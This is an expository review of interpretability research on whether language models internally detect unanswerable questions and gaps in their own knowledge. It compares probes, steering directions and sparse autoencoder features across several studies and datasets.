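Even without the hint, abstentions sometimes appeared among a model's most probable replies when the reply it returned was an answer. Slobodkin and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable replies while the model writes and normally returns only the top one. They counted a question as unanswerable if any of the kept replies was an abstention. For Flan-UL2 on SQuAD 2.0, this raised F1 from 50.1 to 65.4. On answerable questions, the share of exact answers fell by at most about 8 percentage points, so the lower-ranked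 abstentions were concentrated on unanswerable questions.

Slobodkin and colleagues trained the probe, a logistic regression on the final-layer hidden state for the first token of the reply, on 800 examples, half of them unanswerable. Without the hint, it scored between 75.5 and 90.4 across the three models and three datasets. The evidence is clearest on SQuAD 2.0, where the probe on Flan-T5 scored 89.9, while the model's own replies scored 37.3 and abstaining on every question would score 66.7. On NQ, the probe's margin over abstaining on every question is only about 4 points.

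Adding the hint to the prompt barely changed the probe's scores, except for OPT-IML on MuSiQue, where the score rose from 75.5 to 84.9. The hint thus seems to affect how the model uses the information more than whether the information is present.

As a control, Slobodkin and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the embedding layer, before attention brings in any information from the passage. It scored between 15 and 48. This is a weak test because always abstaining would score higher, and the embedding layer cannot reflect cues spread across the question and passage.

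Slobodkin and colleagues compressed the hidden states to three dimensions and plotted them, which revealed three groups. Answerable questions lay on one side, unanswerable questions on which the model abstained lay on the other, and unanswerable questions that the model answered anyway lay in between. The distance between the outer groups is unsurprising because the final layer largely determines the next word, and the model was about to write different words. The middle group is more interesting because the model answered these questions just as it answered the answerable ones, yet their hidden states differed. Slobodkin and colleagues interpret this middle position as a sign of uncertainty.

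They then removed the information to see whether abstention depended on it. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, changes hidden states as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from recovering a chosen property. Slobodkin and colleagues applied it to the final layer of Flan-UL2 as the model began its reply to SQuAD questions. F1 fell from 50.1 to 31.2, and from 65.4 to 32.7 when they counted runner-up replies.

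The share of answerable questions that received an exact answer also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the erasure did some damage beyond abstention. Slobodkin and colleagues do not compare it with erasing an unrelated direction. Because they intervened at the last layer, they may have stopped the model from writing an abstention without removing any signal in earlier layers that the fact was missing.

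### Choosing a direction by its effect

Lavi and colleagues used two newer models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and added a fourth dataset, RepLiQA, whose documents are not on the web. From each dataset they drew 1,200 questions for finding directions, 800 for choosing among them and 2,000 for testing. Half the questions in each set were unanswerable.

1. Run the model on the 1,200 questions. Each prompt contains a passage, a question and an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacks the answer. Record the hidden states at every layer for the formatting tokens between the question and the reply.
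2. Compute the difference-in-means direction for each layer and each of these token positions. Each one is a candidate, so a model with 32 layers and four such positions would yield 128 candidates.
3. Add each candidate to the hidden state at its own layer and position while the model processes the 800 validation questions. Record p, the probability that the reply begins with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The candidate's steering score is the average of ln(p/(1 − p)).
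4. Keep the candidate with the highest steering score. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 on a question, for instance, moves that question's contribution from −2.2 to 2.2.
5. To score a new question, take its hidden state h at the chosen layer and position and compute h·v, where v is the chosen direction scaled to length 1. The model runs normally here, with nothing added.
6. Choose a threshold on the validation questions. If a threshold catches a share T of unanswerable questions and wrongly flags a share F of answerable ones, its distance from perfect detection is √((1 − T)² + F²), and the threshold with the smallest distance wins. Catching 80% and wrongly flagging 15% gives 0.25, which beats catching 90% and wrongly flagging 35%, at 0.36.

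The best-performing directions came from near the middle of both models. They were at layer 16 of 32 in Llama for all four datasets, and at layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma.

### Detection on familiar and new datasets

When test questions came from the same dataset as the direction, F1, averaged over the answerable and unanswerable classes, ranged from 75.9 for Gemma on MuSiQue to 96.4 for Llama on RepLiQA. A logistic regression trained the way Slobodkin and colleagues did it was slightly better. It averaged 86.5 for Llama and 87.8 for Gemma, while the direction averaged 83.7 and 82.4. Both detectors beat the models' own replies, even though the models were prompted to abstain.

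Scores were lowest on MuSiQue for both models, as they were for the probes of Slobodkin and colleagues. *Dr. No* (2026), a paper on steering features in models that process images and text, suggests a possible reason. Whether a MuSiQue question has an answer may become clear only after the model has combined several facts, and a detector that reads only the prompt runs before the model has done this.

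On datasets not used to build the detectors, the order reversed. The classifier's recall on unanswerable questions fell by an average of 30.2 percentage points, and the direction's by only 7.4. The direction was less reliable than this small average loss suggests. The table shows the results for individual pairings for Llama, before and after Lavi and colleagues chose a new threshold for the test dataset.

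| Direction from | Tested on | Unanswerable flagged | Answerable wrongly flagged | Both, with new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0 | 80.3% | 14.8% | – |
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | 97.9% | 83.6% | 76.7%, 22.8% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | 18.5% | 0.4% | 78.1%, 13.0% |
| MuSiQue | RepLiQA | 37.0% | 0.1% | 91.0%, 9.3% |
| NQ | MuSiQue | 96.0% | 71.8% | 95.8%, 70.7% |

The SQuAD direction flagged nearly every MuSiQue question as unanswerable, including the answerable ones, which gave it excellent recall. The MuSiQue direction missed most unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. When recall is averaged across pairings, over-flagging in some offsets the misses in others.

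Choosing a new threshold while keeping the same direction fixed most of these failures. Average F1 rose by 2.7 to 23.7 points, depending on the test dataset, and ended only 2.6 points below that of directions built from the test dataset itself. The NQ direction did not improve on MuSiQue for Llama, though it did for Gemma.

So the direction usually still ranks questions well on a new dataset, but setting the threshold requires labelled examples from that dataset. Lavi and colleagues used all 800 validation questions to set it. They did not adjust the classifier's threshold in the same way, so their comparison may overstate how much worse the classifier generalises. Kamiński and colleagues used AUROC, which measures only ranking. On six newer models, logistic probes trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 0.84 to 0.90 on MuSiQue, and probes trained on MuSiQue scored 0.77 to 0.90 on SQuAD 2.0. Much of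 the classifier's drop in performance may therefore also come from a misplaced threshold.

Lavi and colleagues also tested their passage directions on questions without a passage. On SelfAware, the set of known unknowns, F1 was between 46.0 and 56.7 with the original thresholds and between 71.3 and 78.7 with a new one. On CREPE, which contains forum questions with false premises, F1 was between 35.6 and 46.0 with the original thresholds and between 59.1 and 61.9 with a new one.

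The SelfAware result is hard to interpret because wording alone nearly separates its two classes. CREPE is a cleaner test because all its questions come from the same Reddit forum. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026), a classifier given only the words of CREPE questions reached an AUROC of 0.59, while a difference-in-means direction built from CREPE itself reached 0.74 to 0.78 across five models. Hidden states therefore contain a moderate signal of false premises, though the passage directions capture little of it.

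### Errors in the labels

To find out why their detector failed, Lavi and colleagues read 100 of its errors, 50 from SQuAD 2.0 and 50 from NQ, with equal numbers of questions labelled answerable and unanswerable.

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| The direction was wrong | 53 |
| The dataset's label was wrong | 26 |
| The answer was in the passage but not clearly tied to the question | 12 |
| Faulty or ambiguous grammar | 6 |
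| The passage made sense only with its title | 3 |

One mislabelled question was where the ileum is located. The passage described it as the last part of the small intestine, but the dataset labelled the question unanswerable.

Wrong labels were most common among NQ questions labelled unanswerable, where they accounted for 11 of 25 errors. This follows from how these questions were made, since another paragraph of the same article may well contain the answer too. The detector missed 20.0% of these questions with Llama and 16.6% with Gemma. If the 25 errors are typical, roughly 7% to 9% of the NQ questions labelled unanswerable can be answered from their paragraph.

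However, the true accuracy may not be higher than reported, because Lavi and colleagues checked only cases where the detector disagreed with the label. The detector may also have agreed with some wrong labels, and those cases still count as successes.

### A score without labelled examples

The detectors above all learn from questions that someone has labelled. Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, propose a score that does without labels. They apply the model's output step to the hidden states of every layer, which yields a prediction of the next word at each layer. They then measure how well each layer predicts the words of the question, once with the passage in front of it and once without:

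LI = sum over layers of (H without passage − H with passage)

H is the average of −log₂ p over the question's tokens, where p is the probability the layer gave to each token. If H is 6 bits without the passage and 5 bits with it, that layer adds 1 to the score. A low total means the passage did little to make the question more predictable, and Kim and colleagues treat such questions as unanswerable.

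They report better detection than with semantic entropy and several other confidence measures on three datasets, using at most 16% more computation than a single pass through the model. They estimate that semantic entropy needs about 100 times as much computation as a single pass.

Other results in the paper are less encouraging. On 100 QuAC examples with the prompt "Is this question answerable?", the average score was 0.322 for answerable questions and 0.321 for unanswerable ones. Kim and colleagues also claim an advantage over the probe of Slobodkin and colleagues, but their version of that probe was right on only 17% of NQ questions at the first layer. Reversing its answers would have made it right on 83%, so something probably went wrong with the comparison. Their own score was right on 56% of those questions, or 57% with a prompt that asked about answerability. Lavi and colleagues cite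 the method but did not test it, and the evidence for it remains much weaker than the evidence for probes and directions.

### Recognition or a decision to abstain?

A signal that separates answerable from unanswerable questions may encode that the answer is missing, that the model will abstain, or both. It could also reflect something more general, such as low confidence in whatever answer the model is about to give.

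Wagner tested the last possibility by dividing SelfAware questions into three groups: unanswerable ones, answerable ones the model got right, and answerable ones it got wrong. If the signal were general doubt, the wrongly answered questions should resemble the unanswerable ones. But a probe trained without any wrongly answered questions still told these two groups apart with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. The model's confidence in its answers barely distinguished them.

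But a probe that merely detected SelfAware's trivia-style questions would group them the same way, whether or not the model answered them correctly. CREPE could not show whether this was happening because its long answers are hard to mark as right or wrong.

In a steering experiment, Lavi and colleagues added their direction to the hidden state at varying strengths and recorded how often the models abstained, averaged over the datasets. The results show that the direction is at least connected to abstention.

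| Strength | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Abstention on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |

The added direction could produce the nearly equal abstention rates at strength 2 either by pushing the model towards abstaining regardless of the passage or by making it treat every passage as lacking the answer. At this strength, both explanations predict the same rates. The gap that remains at strength −2 does not distinguish them either, because the model is presumably closer to abstaining on unanswerable questions to begin with and would still abstain on them more often after an equal push in the other direction.

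Lavi and colleagues' selection method gives a better reason to suspect that the direction represents the model's decision to abstain. All the candidates come from the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions, regardless of how the model replied. The steering score is then highest for the candidate that most increases the probability of "un", under a prompt that ends with an instruction to write "unanswerable". A direction that perfectly tracked whether a fact was missing, but had little effect on the first word of the reply, would score lower than one more closely tied to the decision.

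Two results suggest that hidden states reflect more than the model's decision to answer or abstain. Slobodkin and colleagues' probes worked even when the prompt didn't mention abstention and the models mostly answered. Chen and colleagues built a difference-in-means direction from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, without choosing it by its effect on the output. On six datasets that were not used to build it, the direction ranked the answerable version of a pair higher 74% of the time on average. When they asked the same model whether the passages were sufficient, using a prompt designed for that judgement, the figure was 54%. But the direction was far from reliable on some datasets. It scored 71% on SQuAD 2.0 and 58% on a set of invented news stories. On MuSiQue it scored 70%, which was lower than the classifier given only the passages.

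Even these results don't prove that the model recognizes unanswerable questions, because a model can be inclined to abstain and still answer. Suppose a model had a 1% chance of abstaining on answerable questions and a 20% chance on unanswerable ones. It would usually answer both, but a probe that read only this inclination would separate them perfectly. The runner-up replies that Slobodkin and colleagues found show that such inclinations exist under the plain prompt. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the direction still separates answerable from unanswerable questions when the model is equally likely to abstain on both. Neither Slobodkin and colleagues nor Lavi and colleagues ran this test.

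A model's written reasoning is another kind of evidence. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, without saying which bill. The model answered 1940 and attributed the bill to Senator Robert Dole, who was 17 that year. After the researchers added their direction for ambiguous questions at layer 19, the model wrote in its reasoning that there had been several pieces of legislation, and it generated a question about which one the user meant. Itai and colleagues conclude that the intervention changed the model's recognition of uncertainty as well as its reply.

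The example fits that reading, but a model that has been pushed towards declining may also produce a reason to decline. Answerable questions would be the better test, since the model would have to invent an ambiguity. Adding the direction also raised abstention on answerable questions, but Itai and colleagues checked only whether the model abstained, not what reasons it gave. They say it is unresolved what their directions represent. The direction of Lavi and colleagues most likely represents a mixture of unanswerability and a tendency to abstain, since they derived it from the difference in answerability and then selected it for its power to produce abstention.

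## Do models represent the limits of their own knowledge?

A model can in principle tell that a passage lacks the answer to a question by comparing the two. When someone asks for the birthplace of an obscure basketball player without providing a passage, the model has nothing to compare the question with. The question has an answer, but whether the model can give it depends on what the model learned in training. A signal that the model lacks the answer therefore has to carry information about the model as well as the question.

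In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. The estimates partly generalized to new kinds of question, but were poorly calibrated on them. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the models were proprietary and that the team released no code. Most later research uses open models, whose hidden states anyone can read.

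### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need researchers to label a property in advance. It is a small network that learns to express each hidden state as a combination of a few components, called features, out of many thousands. Researchers then search for features that track the property they care about.

The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder rebuilds the hidden state from the active ones:

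a = JumpReLU(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a·W_dec + b_dec

Here x is the hidden state, a is the list of feature activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below the feature's threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Suppose features A, B and C all have a threshold of 1, and their raw values are 0.4, 2.5 and 1.2. Then A is inactive, and the reconstruction is 2.5 times B's direction plus 1.2 times C's direction plus b_dec.

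Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. If λ is 0.5 and feature C reduces the error by only 0.3, the loss is lower without C, so training discourages its use. Without the penalty, the network could use every feature at once, and the features would be no easier to interpret than the original numbers. With it, many features correspond to a recognisable concept. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B, whose hidden states each contain 3,584 numbers.

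Each feature has its own direction, a row of W_dec, so researchers can use it to steer the model. But features are not fixed parts of the model. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) cites evidence that an autoencoder retrained from a different random starting point can learn different features.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched published autoencoders for features that track whether a model recognises a name. They tested the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 on nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database.

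1. The model completes sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", with several facts tested for each entity.
2. An entity counts as known if the model gets at least two facts right and as unknown if it gets all of them wrong. The researchers discard the rest.
3. They record which features are active at the last token of the entity's name.
4. A feature's separation score for unknown entities is the share of unknown entities on which it is active minus the share of known ones. The score for known entities reverses the subtraction.
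5. They compute the score for players, films, cities and songs separately, and rank each feature by its lowest score.

The last step favours general features. A feature that scores 0.6 on players, films and cities but 0.1 on songs ranks below one that scores 0.3 on all four. The labels are specific to the model, because every entity is real and "unknown" means only that this model failed on it. They contain some noise, since the model may guess a fact correctly or know only facts that the researchers did not test.

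In Gemma 2 2B, the best feature for known entities is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The best feature for unknown entities is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Features in the middle layers best separated known from unknown entities. Che and Li tested the two features on 800 entities that were not used in the selection. The known-entity feature had an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity feature had an AUROC of 0.75.

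Ferrando and colleagues also checked 283 songs released after August 2024, the training cutoff they give for the models. They repeated the search for Llama 3.1 8B and included that model in this test.

| Share of new songs | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature active | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-entity feature active | 6% | 22% | 13% |

The difference is in the expected direction for all three models, but the unknown-entity feature missed nearly half of the new songs in both Gemma models. Some misses may be unavoidable, because new songs often share a title with older ones.

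Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features only detect improbable text, since the word "Men" is easy to predict after "12 Angry" but the next piece of an obscure name is not. On ordinary web text, they found almost no correlation between a feature's activation and the probability of the token, at most 0.07. Tokens that activated the unknown-entity feature were somewhat less probable than average, so improbability may explain a small part of the signal.

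Tests with invented names are less informative. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about places such as Norlandia and trained a probe that separated invented from real entities with an AUROC of 1.00 from layer 5 onwards. However, 83% of the names could be classified correctly from the size of their embeddings, which the model looks up before its first layer, so a name can look invented before the model has retrieved anything about it. The same study also separated obscure from well-known real entities with an AUROC of 0.99, which is better evidence that the signal reflects familiarity.

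### Steering and attention to the name

To test whether the features affect abstention, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. They added the unknown-entity feature's direction to the hidden states of the name's last token and the formatting tokens after the question. Abstention rose to nearly 100%, far more than with random features at the same strength. When they instead changed the model's weights so no layer could write along this direction, abstention fell sharply. Steering with the known-entity feature lowered abstention slightly in Gemma and not at all in Llama.

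The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, which had not been trained for chat. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training used a recognition mechanism the base model already had.

The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, and its effect on individual replies was irregular. Without steering, the model replied that the basketball player Leo Barnhorst came from Berlin. At a steering strength of 200, it wrote that it had no access to such information, but at 500, which was within the range the researchers used, it called him a professional soccer player.

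Steering also changed how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. In Gemma 2, certain heads copy facts from the entity's name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. These heads give more weight to the name when the entity is known. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this weight even for known entities, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. An unfamiliar name may both encourage abstention and make the model less able to retrieve facts. The reduction in weight was clear in Gemma 2 2B, where it was larger than for nine of ten random features, and in Llama, where it was larger than for all ten. In Gemma 2 9B, the top feature had a larger effect than only one of the ten.

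Gemma 2 2B's explicit statements matched the internal signal poorly. When asked to answer yes or no to whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model favoured "Yes" even for unknown entities.

Ferrando and colleagues then looked for features that predict errors, using Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B. They excluded questions on which the model abstained and compared feature activations before correct and incorrect answers. The best feature reached an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activates on statements that something is unknown, such as that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It is separate from the entity features, and the researchers selected it by whether the answer was correct, not whether the name was familiar.

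### The "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how such features interact in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a network of 30 million sparse features to imitate the model's MLP calculations. For a given prompt, they traced which features promote or inhibit one another and the next word, then tested the resulting diagram by changing features in the original model.

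When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of him. The tracing suggests that Haiku abstains by default. Features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features for any question, and features for unfamiliar names activate them further. The name Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. The model then replies "Basketball".

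When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they weakened these features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical".

This circuit can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. Lindsey and colleagues explain the error as follows:

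1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features, as it does for any question.
2. Karpathy's name is familiar and activates several of the known-entity and known-answer features, though less strongly than Jordan's name does.
3. These features inhibit the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, so the model goes ahead with an answer.
4. It then produces a plausible guess, a famous paper from Karpathy's field.

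Strongly inhibiting the known-entity and known-answer features made the "can't answer" features more active, and the model eventually abstained. It also abstained without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, whose name did not activate the known-answer features. Artificially activating those features made it attribute an invented paper to him.

The account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model abstain on the Jordan question, and most interventions needed strengths well above the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues also say their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from the successes. The Karpathy case shows one way a hallucination can arise, but not how many hallucinations arise that way.

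### Predicting success before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looked for a signal that predicts whether a model's answer will be right, and called it the in-advance correctness direction. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia questions from TriviaQA, recording each model's hidden state at the last token of the question, before it began to answer. The direction is the mean hidden state for questions the model answered correctly minus the mean for those it did not, so a high score along it predicts a correct answer. Predictions were usually best in layers between the middle and the end of the model. About 160 questions were enough to find a usable direction, and 2,560 gave the same performance as the full set of more than 48,000.

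The team compared the direction with the confidence that each model stated when asked, and with an assessor, a classifier that has no access to the model's hidden states. The assessor's input is a list of numbers that a separate OpenAI model produces from the question's text, so it can use the question's meaning as well as its words. The team used the same questions, all from TriviaQA, to find the direction and train the assessor. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

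| Test questions | Direction | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

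On TriviaQA, the assessor beat the direction for five of the six models, so the text of a trivia question reveals much about whether a model will get it right. On new datasets, the direction beat both alternatives for every model on people and cities, and for most models on medals and arithmetic. One exception was the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated confidence scored 0.91 on simple arithmetic, against 0.84 for the direction.

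On GSM8K, the trivia direction did little or no better than chance. Hidden states may still carry a signal of success on word problems, since the researchers report decent results when training and test questions came from the same dataset and do not list GSM8K as an exception. That signal probably lies along a different direction from the one for trivia. Recalling a fact and working through several steps can fail for different reasons, and mistakes in the later steps may be hard to foresee from the question.

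Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt urged them to answer. The questions that received this reply scored lower on the direction than those the models answered wrongly, so the researchers suggest that the direction also measures confidence. The low scores are partly due to the method, because the researchers counted "I don't know" as incorrect when they computed the direction, but that does not explain why these questions scored lower than other incorrect ones.

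### Recognising a name, knowing a fact and predicting an error

These studies measure three different things: whether a model recognises a name, whether it knows the fact that the user wants, and whether it answers correctly. A model may recognise a name without knowing the fact, as with Karpathy. It may also guess correctly without knowing the fact, or have the facts it needs and make a mistake in using them.

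Ferrando and colleagues could not have selected their entity features for knowledge of a particular fact. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the name comes before the words that specify the fact, and Gemma's attention only brings in information from earlier tokens. The hidden state at "Men" is therefore the same whether the sentence continues with the director or the release date. At most, it can indicate how much the model is likely to recall about the film in general.

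The correctness direction draws on the whole question, so it could reflect knowledge of the fact, but it might also measure fame. The questions about people all ask for a birth year, and those about cities all ask for a country, so a signal that only tracked how well known each person or city is would still predict success. Two of Mistral 7B's answers suggest that the direction measures fame. The model gave 1892 instead of 1882 as the birth year of A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, but the question had one of the highest scores among those it got wrong. The question about the less famous actor Jim Carter had one of the lowest scores among those it got right. A better test would ask many questions about the same entities, including some the model answers correctly and some it doesn't. Correctly and incorrectly answered questions about the same entity should get similar scores if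 the direction measures name recognition, and different scores if it measures knowledge.

Facts from after the training cutoff add another complication, because the date in a question may warn the model even if it has no sense of what it knows. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, separated the effect of the cutoff from that of ignorance by including obscure facts from before the cutoff. One such question asks who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Qwen3-1.7B confidently names the wrong actor. Its results on all 784 questions were:

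| Questions | Number | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 143 | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 19% | 30% | 50% |

All 147 abstentions were on questions about events after the cutoff. The model never abstained on questions about obscure older facts, although it got two thirds of them wrong. Nearly every question about later events names a year, and Kazei wrote many of them to elicit abstention, so the model may have learned only to decline questions with recent dates. Ferrando and colleagues' check on new songs avoids most of this problem, since song titles rarely contain a date.

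Kazei also compared probes that predict whether Qwen3-1.7B will answer correctly with classifiers that use only information about the prompt, such as its words, its topic and whether it concerns an obscure fact. The hidden states added at most 3 percentage points of accuracy, which is within the noise. On the obscure questions alone, the probe was 2.5 points worse than the best of these classifiers.

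The result depends strongly on the model. On TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions, hidden states from Llama 3.2 3B added between 21 and 25 points, and the probe kept most of its advantage when Kazei applied it to a different dataset. Size does not seem to explain the difference, because a larger Qwen model gave nearly the same margins as the small one. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers looked for questions the model answered confidently but wrongly and trained it to abstain on them, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. That training may have strengthened the signal, but a comparison of three model families cannot establish this.

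### Do models use these features?

Steering with the unknown-entity feature had a large effect, but at strengths the feature may never reach on its own. Che and Li therefore repeated the experiment and then limited the feature to values that occur naturally. Strong steering along the feature's direction, from the entity's name to the end of the prompt, raised Gemma 2 2B's abstention on unknown entities from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature at the name to a value near the top of its natural range raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Setting it there to the extreme value produced by strong steering raised abstention by 12 points.

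They also swapped values between questions. Gemma abstains 28 points more often on questions about unknown entities than on matched questions about known ones. If the unknown-entity feature caused this difference, copying its value from a question about an unknown entity into the matched question about a known one should raise abstention by up to 28 points, and copying in the other direction should lower it. They repeated the test with difference-in-means directions computed from the hidden states of known and unknown entities.

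| Signal | Model | Share of the difference reproduced by copying "unknown" values in | Share removed by copying "known" values in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Difference-in-means direction | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Difference-in-means direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the four single-feature effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. The directions had much larger effects, so the familiarity signal does influence abstention, but most of it lies outside these two features. In Llama, the direction's natural value was almost enough to produce abstention, yet replacing it hardly reduced abstention. Other tokens or layers may carry the same information and compensate for the change. This could also explain why Ferrando and colleagues saw a large drop in abstention when they removed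 a feature's direction from the whole model, while Che and Li saw only a small one when they edited just the last token of the name.

In another test, Gemma's accuracy on questions about an entity was 11 percentage points higher when the prompt used the entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" for the video game, than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the alias closed almost all of this gap, but copying only the known-entity feature closed none of it. The hidden state therefore contains what the model needs to retrieve the fact, but this feature does not supply it.

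Other replications also found larger effects from directions than from single features. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) extended the work to Polish and found that steering along a familiarity direction could increase or decrease abstention. Steering towards familiarity raised the share of coherent invented answers about unknown entities from 27% to 100%. Random directions of the same size garbled the text and never produced a Polish abstention. Galeone and colleagues found a single feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active on 88% of invented names and no real ones, but multiplying its activity by up to 50 did not change how often the model abstained. Che and Li also cite a replication on a Qwen model in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration.

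Patel and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to separate features linked to uncertainty from features linked to errors. To find the error features, they compared confident errors with confident correct answers. To find the uncertainty features, they compared uncertain correct answers with confident correct ones. Of the 137 features linked only to errors that they tested in Llama 3.1 8B, 68% had almost no effect on accuracy when suppressed. Suppressing a single feature linked only to uncertainty could lower accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

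Features can predict errors without causing them. Just three features linked to both errors and uncertainty predicted, with an AUROC of about 0.79, whether Llama's answer was right. When Patel and colleagues used them to decide which questions Llama should answer, its accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, but it answered only 53% of the questions. These figures imply that about 40% of the answers it withheld would have been correct.

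*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between prediction and control in two Gemma 3 models. On eight multiple-choice datasets, sparse features predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.72. The researchers selected features that seemed likely to influence the answer and changed them one at a time in the question or answer options. This corrected the model's error in 0.19% of trials, compared with 0.06% for random features.

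They also tested a detector from *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which uses the 100 features that most strongly favour a wrong answer over the right one. The HalluSAE paper describes these features as mechanistically responsible for errors. In a version adapted for Gemma 3, 95.5% of the detector's features were closely tied to superficial properties such as the option letter, the prompt's format or the topic. However, a feature was counted as closely tied if it ranked in the top fifth on any of four measures, so 59% of features would meet this criterion by chance if the measures were independent. A comparison with randomly chosen features is more telling, because they predicted errors almost as well (AUROC 0.761) as the detector's own features (0.775).

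## Do different kinds of unanswerable question share one internal signal?

Most of the signals described so far were each found using one kind of question, such as questions whose passage lacks the answer or questions about people the model knows little about. A model might have a single general signal that a question has no proper answer, whatever the reason. A probe trained on maths problems with a missing quantity would then also recognise known unknowns. Alternatively, each reason a question is unanswerable could have its own signal, and the maths probe would do no better than guessing on known unknowns. The signals could also be distinct but partly overlap. A probe would then work on questions that are unanswerable for other reasons, but less well than on new questions of the kind it was trained on.

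If all kinds of unanswerable question share one internal signal, developers could train a detector on maths problems, which are easy to label, and use it for every kind. Otherwise, they need labelled examples of each kind.

### Transfer within and between grounds

In October 2026, Kamiński and colleagues tested whether probes transfer between datasets, using six open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters. They used six datasets, two for each of three reasons a question can be unanswerable. SUM and UMWP contain maths problems that omit information, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue contain questions about passages, and SelfAware and KUQ contain known unknowns. Each dataset has about 600 questions, half of them unanswerable. The team trained a logistic probe on one dataset and applied it to another without adjusting anything. For each model, they used the same layer for all probes, choosing the one with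 the best average score when training and test questions came from the same dataset.

| Trained on → tested on | AUROC, range across six models |
|---|---|
| Same dataset (average) | 0.94–0.98 |
| One maths set → the other | 0.77–0.97 |
| One passage set → the other | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths ↔ SQuAD 2.0 | 0.38–0.94 |
| Maths ↔ MuSiQue | 0.17–0.90 |
| SelfAware → SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

Transfer between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason worked in every model and in both directions. Transfer between maths and passages varied widely, although both involve missing information. An AUROC of 0.17 means that, given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the probe usually ranked the answerable one as less answerable, so reversing its scores would give 0.83. Whatever the probe learned from the first dataset was also present in the second, but had the opposite relation to answerability.

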